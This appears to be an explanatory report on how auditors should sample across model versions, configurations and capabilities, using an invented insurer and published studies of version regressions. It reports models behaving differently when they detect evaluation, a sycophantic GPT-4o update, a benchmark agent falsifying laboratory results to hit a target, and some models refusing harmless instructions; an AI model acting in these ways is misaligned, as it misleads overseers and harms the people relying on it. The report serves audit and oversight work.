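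Organisations that certify companies' management systems face a similar problem when a company has dozens of offices or factories and the certifier cannot visit them all. Clause 9.1.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, covers sampling across sites that carry out the same activity, and requires the certifier to document its reasons for the sampling plan. The clause appears in full in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers. A note adds that sampling is not appropriate where the sites do different things, so a certifier could not use visits to three warehouses to assess a laboratory.

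The clause is about places where people work and does not mention model versions, so this rule applies to AI systems only by analogy. Each version or configuration corresponds to a site, and each capability to an activity. The auditor may then sample across V1 to V5 to support a claim about recommendations, but may not use recommendations to support a claim about letters.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has since added requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. It defines "technical areas" by the field of AI, such as computer vision or language processing, by the application, such as fraud detection or healthcare, or by both. These areas are meant to ensure that the audit team has the right knowledge, not to guide sampling. They are also too broad to serve as capabilities. Recommending a denial and writing the letter about it are both language processing applied to insurance, but a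 model can write an excellent letter defending a bad decision.

The analogy is weakest where it assumes that model versions with the same task and instructions will behave alike. Two offices that do the same work under the same manual will probably do it in similar ways, and a visitor can often see where they differ, but model versions can differ for reasons that no document records. Versions must therefore share a capability to be grouped, but the auditor also needs evidence that they behave alike.

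To check whether two versions can be grouped, the auditor can draw 300 past cases at random, run both versions on each one and compare the recommendations. If they agree every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than 1% of such cases. Versions that agree can be grouped even if both are wrong, because a sample from either would reveal the shared error.

Auditors often need no such test to group configurations. If the insurer changed only the letter template while V2 was in use, and the assistant makes its recommendation before it uses the template, the auditor can pool V2's recommendations from before and after the change and separate only its letters. Even when grouping is justified, the conclusion applies only to the group as a whole.

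### European rules on representative samples

EU law is more explicit than the ISO standards about populations that change and about who the sample has to represent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for the platform audits in which EY used its 25-item samples. It covers only very large online platforms and search engines, so it does not apply to the insurer, but it is a useful checklist for defining any population that changes.

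Article 12 tells auditors to choose the sample size and method so as to minimise detection risk, without interference from the company under audit. The sample has to be representative, and the auditor must consider, as appropriate:

- the whole audit period
- relevant changes to the service during the period
- relevant changes to the context in which the company provides it
- features of the algorithms, including personalisation
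- other characteristics or divisions of the data
- concerns about particular groups, such as minors, vulnerable people and minorities

The auditor must justify the sample size and method in the audit report. According to Recital 33, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, the aim is to minimise what ISA 530 calls sampling risk. Personalisation in effect gives different users different systems, so under the recital the auditor should sample from the separate groups of users it creates, or else identify the margin of error and justify why it is acceptable.

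For the insurer, the service changes with each move from V1 to V5 and with any new configuration in between. A change in context might be a winter storm that brings in thousands of flood cases, a type the assistant had rarely handled. Even if the assistant doesn't personalise anything, customers who write in a second language or send handwritten documents could still get worse results than others.

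A sample can represent the whole population and still provide little evidence about such a group. If 2% of customers write in a second language, a random sample of 299 cases will contain about six of theirs. If none of the six is a failure, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 39% at 95% confidence. Under the regulation, the auditor decides whether this is good enough. Stating a margin of error, the recital's second option, at least makes the weakness visible, but a claim about the group itself requires making the group a separate stratum.

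The regulation also requires each audit period to begin when the last one ended. If the company failed to comply for only part of the period, the report has to say so. An auditor can document this only if the sample keeps the parts of the year separate, which is a good reason to record the version and date of every item.

### The insurer's fifteen cells

Five versions and three capabilities give a grid of 15 cells, each of which can be a population of its own:

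| Version | Decisions | Share of the year | Extracting facts | Recommending | Writing letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 400,000 | 33.3% | V1 facts | V1 recommendations | V1 letters |
| V2 | 300,000 | 25.0% | V2 facts | V2 recommendations | V2 letters |
| V3 | 60,000 | 5.0% | V3 facts | V3 recommendations | V3 letters |
| V4 | 340,000 | 28.3% | V4 facts | V4 recommendations | V4 letters |
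| V5 | 100,000 | 8.3% | V5 facts | V5 recommendations | V5 letters |

The claim about this year's denials covers the whole column of recommendations. A claim that the current assistant writes correct letters covers only the cell for V5 letters. If the insurer gave V4 new instructions halfway through its use, its row might have to be split in two, making 18 cells.

Ruling out a 5% failure rate in every cell at 95% confidence takes 59 clean results per cell, or 885 across all 15. Because every case passes through all three capabilities, the auditor can get these results from 59 cases for each of the five versions, or 295 cases in all. Whether all 15 cells deserve the same effort is covered later.

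When one case is used for several cells, the auditor needs to take care over which cell an error belongs to. Suppose a pipe burst on 3 March, the customer's policy ended on 5 March, and the assistant misread the date of the burst as 8 March. It then recommended denial, correctly applying the policy to the wrong date. The recommendation is correct given the extracted facts, so by that standard only the extraction fails, but the denial is wrongful given the customer's documents. The auditor should record both verdicts, because the first shows which capability needs repair and the second bears on the claim about wrongful denials.

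Brundage and colleagues would object to testing only the cells in the grid. They argue that safe components can make an unsafe whole, and that auditors should treat the company itself as the most important level of analysis. For example, if each of the three capabilities fails in 1% of cases and the failures never coincide, 3% of customers meet a fault, although each capability meets a 1% limit on its own. The insurer's auditor therefore also needs to treat the 1.2 million complete cases as a population, alongside the 15 cells. The same sampled cases can be used for both if the auditor also records whether each customer got the right outcome and a correct explanation.

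## Checking that the list is complete and the tested system is the real one

Suppose the insurer's decision log leaves out V3's decisions because V3 ran on separate servers and nobody copied its records. The auditor draws 299 cases at random from the 1.14 million in the log and finds no wrongful denials. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the logged cases are wrongful denials. But the claim covers 1.2 million decisions, and the sample contains no information about the 60,000 missing from the log.

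The damage is easy to calculate. Let m be the share of the population missing from the list and u the upper bound for the part on the list. In the worst case every missing item is a failure, so the bound for the whole population is:

(1 − m) × u + m

With m at 5% and u at 1%, the overall bound is 5.95%. If the auditor tests ten times as many cases, u falls to 0.1%, but the bound only falls to about 5.1%. No sample from this log, however large, can bring it below 5%. V3 is unlikely to have got every missing case wrong, but the sample can't rule that out, and records sometimes go missing for the same reason that decisions go wrong.

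An auditor with a complete list can still test the wrong system. For example, the insurer's test server might run V5 with last month's instructions while the system customers use has this month's.

### Portfolio blindness and configuration drift

Brundage and colleagues call both problems abstraction errors, meaning that an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Portfolio blindness is judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. The riskier system may be an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product. Auditors can make this mistake without being deceived, because it is easy to audit whatever is easiest to understand, often without meaning to.

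Configuration drift occurs when the settings around a model change after the test, or when the tested settings already differed from those in real use. The weights stay the same, but the company might relax a filter's threshold, swap in a different safety classifier, or route some users to another model at certain times of day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions for users on the platform X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok's weights with the approved instructions would not have detected the changes.

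### Reconciling the inventory with other records

To check for missing versions, the auditor compares the company's inventory of versions and configurations with records that other people keep for other purposes.

| Record | What it could reveal | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs | A version that served users but is not in the inventory | Someone renamed the version |
| Computing records | A large training run with no resulting version in the inventory | The run failed and left nothing usable |
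| Bills | More use of the model than the decision log accounts for | Retries and staff tests |
| Incident reports and complaints | A decision that nobody logged | The customer gave the wrong date |

The auditor has to compare the inventory with the logs and bills in both directions. The auditor traces each version in the inventory to the logs and bills to confirm that it existed and ran on the stated dates, since a wrong date would assign decisions to the wrong version. The auditor also traces each entry in the logs and bills back to the inventory. Only this second check can reveal versions missing from the inventory, just as auditors look for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents.

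Suppose the insurer rents its model from a provider and each case takes three calls, one per task. A log of 1.14 million cases implies 3.42 million calls. If the provider billed for 3.6 million, the extra 180,000 calls could account for 60,000 missing cases. Real bills will not match this neatly, so the auditor has to ask what explains the difference and test the explanation.

The auditor can also use the zero-failure formula to measure how complete the log is. Every case ends in a letter, so the auditor can draw 299 letters at random from the mailing contractor's records and look for each one in the log. If V3's cases were missing, about 15 of the letters would have no entry. If all 299 have entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters are missing from the log. Combined with 299 clean decisions, this puts the overall bound at just under 2%, with at least 90% confidence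 instead of 95% because either sample could mislead. Lowering the overall bound to 1% takes 598 letters and 598 decisions. The check only works if the contractor's records and the log are created separately. If one program both writes the log entry and orders the letter, a crash could lose both.

Computing records are especially useful when auditing an AI developer because it is hard to train a large model without leaving a trace in them. Brundage and colleagues note that a company unable to account for its computing power may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. They propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the first level typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements and cannot detect undisclosed systems or training runs. Access to computing records begins at the second level. The third, which they considered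 not yet feasible in January 2026, includes automated detection of undisclosed training.

### Detecting changes from outside

A customer who rents a model sends requests to an endpoint, an address with a name such as "gpt-4.1". The name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer.

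The researchers sent a single letter, "x", and asked for one token in reply. The returned values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because other users' requests are running on the same hardware. The method therefore compares averages over repeated requests. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first group of responses, bᵢ the average in the second, and k the number of different tokens observed, the test statistic is:

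S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the researchers shuffle all the responses into two random groups, recalculate S, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled values are almost never as large as the original S, the two original groups probably came from different systems.

They tested the method on five small models with downloadable weights and 290 altered copies. When the method scored one comparison with an altered copy and one without, it gave the altered copy the higher score about 91% of the time. The figure was 88% for a set of algebra questions and 67% for a method that compares the text of the answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the new method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text comparison.

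Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, though not every endpoint for the whole period. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

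Nobody has confirmed that these were changes to the models. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so the 37 cases are best read as shifts in output to investigate. The strict threshold may also have hidden smaller changes.

The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an auditor who tests one endpoint for a month has about a 7% chance of a change partway through. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. An auditor could cheaply run the check alongside the main tests, but only where the service returns the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

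Some changes have a known cause. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Their other main example is weaker. They say that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% within three months "without any version change", but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind these figures compared explicitly different versions. The study is therefore evidence about releases, not silent updates.

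### What providers disclose

If providers announced every change, auditors would have less need for such detective work. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on up to 29 questions about public disclosure. The average score was 44% of the maximum. Seven of the nine publish safety figures, but it is much harder to establish which system those figures describe:

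| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned names for its models | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the version in use is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic is the only provider that names the version it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the version that customers use.

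One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study also covers only public information, so an auditor inside a company may be able to establish much more. One way to do this is to identify each deployed model by a content hash, as the hosting company Replicate does. The hash is a short code computed from the model's files, so even a small change to them produces a different code. If the insurer recorded this code with every decision, the auditor could compare it with the code of the version under test. The code would have to cover the instructions and filters as well as the weights, or it would miss configuration drift.

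Without hashes, the auditor can replay past cases. Suppose the auditor sends 300 of V5's logged cases through the test server twice. If the two runs differ from each other on 2% of cases but from the log on 10%, random variation is not enough to explain the gap, and the test server is probably running something other than what customers had.

### How the company under audit can influence the result

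EU rules forbid a platform to interfere with its auditor's choice of sample, but a company can influence the result before the auditor chooses. The simplest way is to offer a favourable variant. Suppose a developer has ten variants that each fail 5% of the time, and runs a 59-item test on all of them. Each variant has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 39%. If the developer presents only that variant and its test, the result looks like good evidence of a failure rate below 5%. The developer has not falsified anything and may believe that it picked the best variant. The auditor can prevent this by choosing versions from the reconciled inventory and running new tests.

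A company that learns the test items can improve its system's performance on those items without improving it elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, but they expect this to only reduce the problem.

The company can also change the model after the audit. In 2022 Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed a defence called manipulation-proof estimation. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues explain and test it in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*. The auditor records the model's answers to a set of inputs and later submits the same inputs again. The auditor chooses the set so that any model giving the same answers must also have nearly the same value of the property under audit, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups.

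For example, suppose a simple system denies every case above a fixed sum, which the auditor does not know. It approves a case for $4,000 and denies one for $4,100, so the limit lies between them. If 1% of all cases fall in that range, the company can change the denial rate by at most one percentage point without changing either decision, even if it knows both test cases.

In general, let H be the family of models the company might be using, h* the model under audit and T the set of test inputs. The models that remain possible are those in H that agree with h* on every input in T. If μ(h) is the property for model h, the estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε when

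max |μ(h) − μ(h′)| < ε

for all pairs h and h′ that remain possible. The strength of the guarantee depends on H. The family of fixed limits is so small that two answers nearly settle the matter. A language model could in principle give the right answers on T and almost anything elsewhere, so the same guarantee would require a far larger set of tests.

Godinot and colleagues also object that real models change too often. Companies retrain them, gain new users and make small adjustments, so some answers on T will change even if the property does not. A language model can also give different answers in two runs of the same version. The researchers therefore allowed a few answers to differ and tested this relaxed method on records of 6,172 American defendants. For decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, it reached one level of precision with up to 400 fewer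 queries (about 66%). For linear models, plain random sampling did best. The original method was never substantially better than random sampling for either type of model, which is a good reason for an auditor to draw a fresh random sample after each important change.

### Models that recognise a test

Even the right version in the right configuration may behave differently during an audit. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work by OpenAI and the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research showing that models may act differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

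A larger sample does not help with this, because every test item could have the same effect. Real cases replayed word for word give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented cases do. The auditor can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in logged decisions of the same kind. A much lower rate in the tests would be a warning, although it could have other causes, such as easier test cases.

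### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of these checks need internal records, which outside evaluators have seldom had. That began to change in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

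The terms differ considerably between METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) report METR's terms. UA.News describes Apollo's access, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
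|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed claims, specific models and set periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
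| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance, with no veto on publication | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's response | May say publicly whether the redactions were justified | May explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's terms are the best Anthropic offers, while the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, on the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

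The most important difference for sampling is who defines the list. At OpenAI, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, but only from that run. It could reach a sound conclusion about the run and still know little about OpenAI's other models, which leads to portfolio blindness. At Anthropic, METR can look more widely, but it probably can't draw its own random sample of customers' requests because customer data is excluded.

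Talking to staff also matters, since an employee may mention a version missing from the list. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the limits on such conversations and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

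Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

An evaluator who cannot see part of the list can still ask how large that part is. If a company withholds three of its 30 versions and the other 27 all pass, the evaluator should report that up to 10% of the versions could be faulty.

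## What an audit misses if it tests only the latest release

The latest release of an AI system is usually the easiest version for an auditor to get and run. Suppose the insurer's auditor tests only V5, draws 299 of its decisions at random and finds no wrongful denials. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that V5 wrongly recommended denial in fewer than 1% of its cases. But V5 made only 100,000 of the year's 1.2 million decisions, or 8.3%, and the claim being audited covers the whole year. If the auditor counts every decision by the other versions as a failure, as in the worst-case calculation for V3's missing records, the upper bound on the year's failure rate is almost 92%. The earlier versions can't plausibly have been that bad, but the auditor can't rule it out from the V5 sample alone.

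### Four gaps

For the insurer, the largest gap would be leaving out the earlier versions that made decisions in the audit period. V1 alone handled four times as many cases as V5. Replacing V1 did not correct its past mistakes, so a customer it wrongly turned down in February is still out of pocket in December unless someone reopens the case.

Older versions may also still be in use. Some providers let customers stay on one version, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them. Even a customer who asks for the newest model may get an older one, as happens when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request.

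Companies withdraw some versions within days of release, before the auditor arrives. These versions may have left little trace outside the company's own logs.

A developer may hold an unreleased model that is more capable than anything it sells. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit of OpenAI's latest public model just before Astra's release would have missed the stronger model inside the company, which is a form of portfolio blindness. OpenAI evidently sees a risk in models that only its staff can use, because it introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models.

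### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented short-lived version is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

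OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. An auditor who tested the latest release on 2 May would have tested the restored version. That version was also in use on 20 April, so comparing the releases from those two dates would have shown no change.

A random sample from the whole year would do only slightly better. Five days are 1.4% of a year, so if people used ChatGPT equally every day, a sample of 299 answers would contain about four from the update. A sample of 59 would contain none 44% of the time.

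The auditor would first have to know that the version existed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name. It did not proactively announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle. An auditor who listed versions from public announcements would probably have missed it, but the company's deployment logs should show it.

Finding the version would not have been enough, because OpenAI had tested the update before release and missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

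The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. An auditor who tested each change separately might have found nothing wrong.

### If newer versions really are safer

An auditor might reply that developers fix problems as they go, so newer versions are safer and the latest one is what matters. For a claim about the past year, this is an argument against testing only V5. Suppose the insurer's versions had these failure rates, which are invented:

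| Version | Decisions | Rate of wrongful denial | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 400,000 | 2.0% | 8,000 |
| V2 | 300,000 | 1.2% | 3,600 |
| V3 | 60,000 | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| V4 | 340,000 | 1.0% | 3,400 |
| V5 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Whole year | 1,200,000 | 1.4% | 17,000 |

V5's rate of wrongful denials is well below the 1% limit in the claim about this year's denials, but the rate for the whole year is above it. An auditor who tested only V5 would approve a false claim and miss 16,500 of the 17,000 wrongful denials. The more the insurer improved its assistant during the year, the more V5's rate understates the rate for the whole year.

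Several groups of researchers have run the same tests on successive releases, and their results don't support the assumption that each version is at least as safe as the one before. A company therefore can't rely on that assumption to carry a good audit result over to its next version without new tests.

### Successors that did worse

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break rules to reach a performance target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 invented workplace scenarios, each with one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes the target attractive. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other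 25. Four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median of 3 or more counted as misconduct. No model scored its own runs.

The researchers ran nine pairs of older and newer models from the same product families:

| Family | Versions | Older model | Newer model | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
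| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
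| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculating the change for both versions. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. They kept the two forms of each scenario together because tests that similar are not independent. For the same reason, they counted Claude Opus 4.7's 80 clean runs as 40 clean scenarios, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 8.8%.

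Misconduct rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the choice of scenarios could explain. Average severity did fall clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The results are therefore good evidence that a successor can be worse, but not of how often this happens. Li and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as rates in real use. The scenarios deliberately put agents under pressure, every model ran at the setting that makes its output least variable, and no human checked the AI judges.

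*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found a similar reversal across a longer series, four generations of Google's Gemma models. The study used an automated search for prompts that got harmful answers, and another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful and not a refusal. The success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

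Mitra ran the search three times per model, each from a different random starting point. All three results for Gemma 3 were higher than all three for Gemma 2 and for Gemma 4. This is still weak evidence, because comparing two models gives only six results. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. An earlier version of the paper reported significant differences, which Mitra withdrew after attributing them to a software error.

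A simpler test in the same paper supports the pattern. Mitra gave each model 400 standard prompts without any search, and the rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is about three standard errors if the prompts count as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of judge remains a weakness, because a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it checked. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters and gained the ability to process images over the series, so the study can't show what caused the change.

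Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall, but not for every kind of harm. Its rate for cybercrime was 1.9%, down from 83.3% in Gemma 3. Its rate for misinformation was 52.8%, up from 16.7% in Gemma 2, though the three Gemma 4 runs varied widely. Someone who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 because of the lower average could have got a worse model for their purpose.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used people instead of AI judges. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, half of them with images. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to four newer or larger ones from the same developers, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers. These were the shares of attempts that succeeded:

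| Earlier model | Later model | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Seventeen people rated the first set of answers and twelve rated the second, so differences in how strictly the two groups rated could explain some of the change. They could not easily explain all of it, because two rates rose while two fell. The paper's main text also gives lower first-round figures for GPT-4o and Claude than its full table does, and using those lower figures would make the two models' rises larger. Ford and colleagues point out that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often. Some of the earlier models' low rates came from declining to answer, which is safe but not always useful.

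The average for GPT also hides two opposite changes. The rate rose from 9% to 27% with images but fell from 30% to 26% with text alone. An auditor who tested both versions using only text prompts would have reported a small improvement.

### How a downward trend can include regressions

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the planner for a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm, and could either refuse or plan the robot's actions. An AI judge decided whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models broke them 54.4% of the time, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

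Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' order by release date with their order by violation rate. A value of −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. The correlation was −0.61 for all 72 models, −0.40 for proprietary models and −0.46 for those with public weights. The improvement among public-weight models remained after the researchers accounted for model size.

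This does not contradict the regressions, because a correlation describes a whole set of models and not each step. The formula for n models without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's rank by date and its rank by violation rate. In the invented insurer example, the versions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by date and 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1 by failure rate, where 1 is the lowest rate. The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120, or −0.7. That is a stronger downward trend than the one across the 72 models, yet V3 failed about twice as often as V2.

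A correlation of −0.61 is compatible with many newer models being less safe than older ones. If dates and violation rates follow a joint normal distribution, the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer about 72% of the time, or about 64% of the time among proprietary models. A single upgrade is probably even less reliable as an improvement, because a model and its direct successor are usually closer together in time than two randomly chosen models. Nakao and Takemoto note that the general trend hides uneven progress in families such as Gemini and Qwen.

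They found steady improvement in GPT and Claude, the two families in which Ford and colleagues found rises. The studies covered different versions and different kinds of harm, so both results may be right. A model can become better at refusing to endanger a patient and worse at resisting a misleading image. Improvement may also have a drawback, since the Claude models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. An insurer would also count a model's refusal to process a valid case as a failure.

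### What a comparison of the first and newest versions hides

An auditor who tests only the oldest and newest versions of a model can be wrong about the versions in between, because their results may not fall in the middle. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They had 32 models from seven families write code for 119 programming tasks, 100 times each, and tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. Each family had three successive versions of its main model.

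In all seven families, the newest main model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first. The researchers also measured a security gap, which is the share of tasks on which a model given 50 attempts produces working code but none that is also secure. From the first version to the middle one, this gap widened by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. At the newest version, Z.ai's gap was 7.7 points narrower than at the first, while Qwen's and Moonshot's were not clearly different from where they started. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the widening in all three families.

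The worsening showed up only when each model had more than one attempt. The middle versions were about as secure as the first on a typical try, but on some tasks they could no longer produce a secure answer at all. An auditor who ran every test once would have missed this even after testing all three versions.

The newest versions did worse than older ones on some types of weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on more than half of the 16 most common types. OpenAI's newest models also sometimes wrote code that read beyond the memory set aside for its data, a mistake GPT-4o never made in these tests. Some types of weakness appear in only one or two tasks, so the results for individual types are less certain than the overall results.

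Santos de Moura and colleagues could not run Gemini 1.5 themselves because Google no longer offers it, so they reused results that the benchmark's creators had published earlier. An auditor who waits until the end of the year may likewise find that a version is no longer available and only its records remain.

A new version can also be more accurate on average yet make mistakes that the old one didn't. For *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages answered search queries, then compared the grades with human ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1, yet it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. For the insurer, those would be customers whose valid cases the old version approved and the new one denies.

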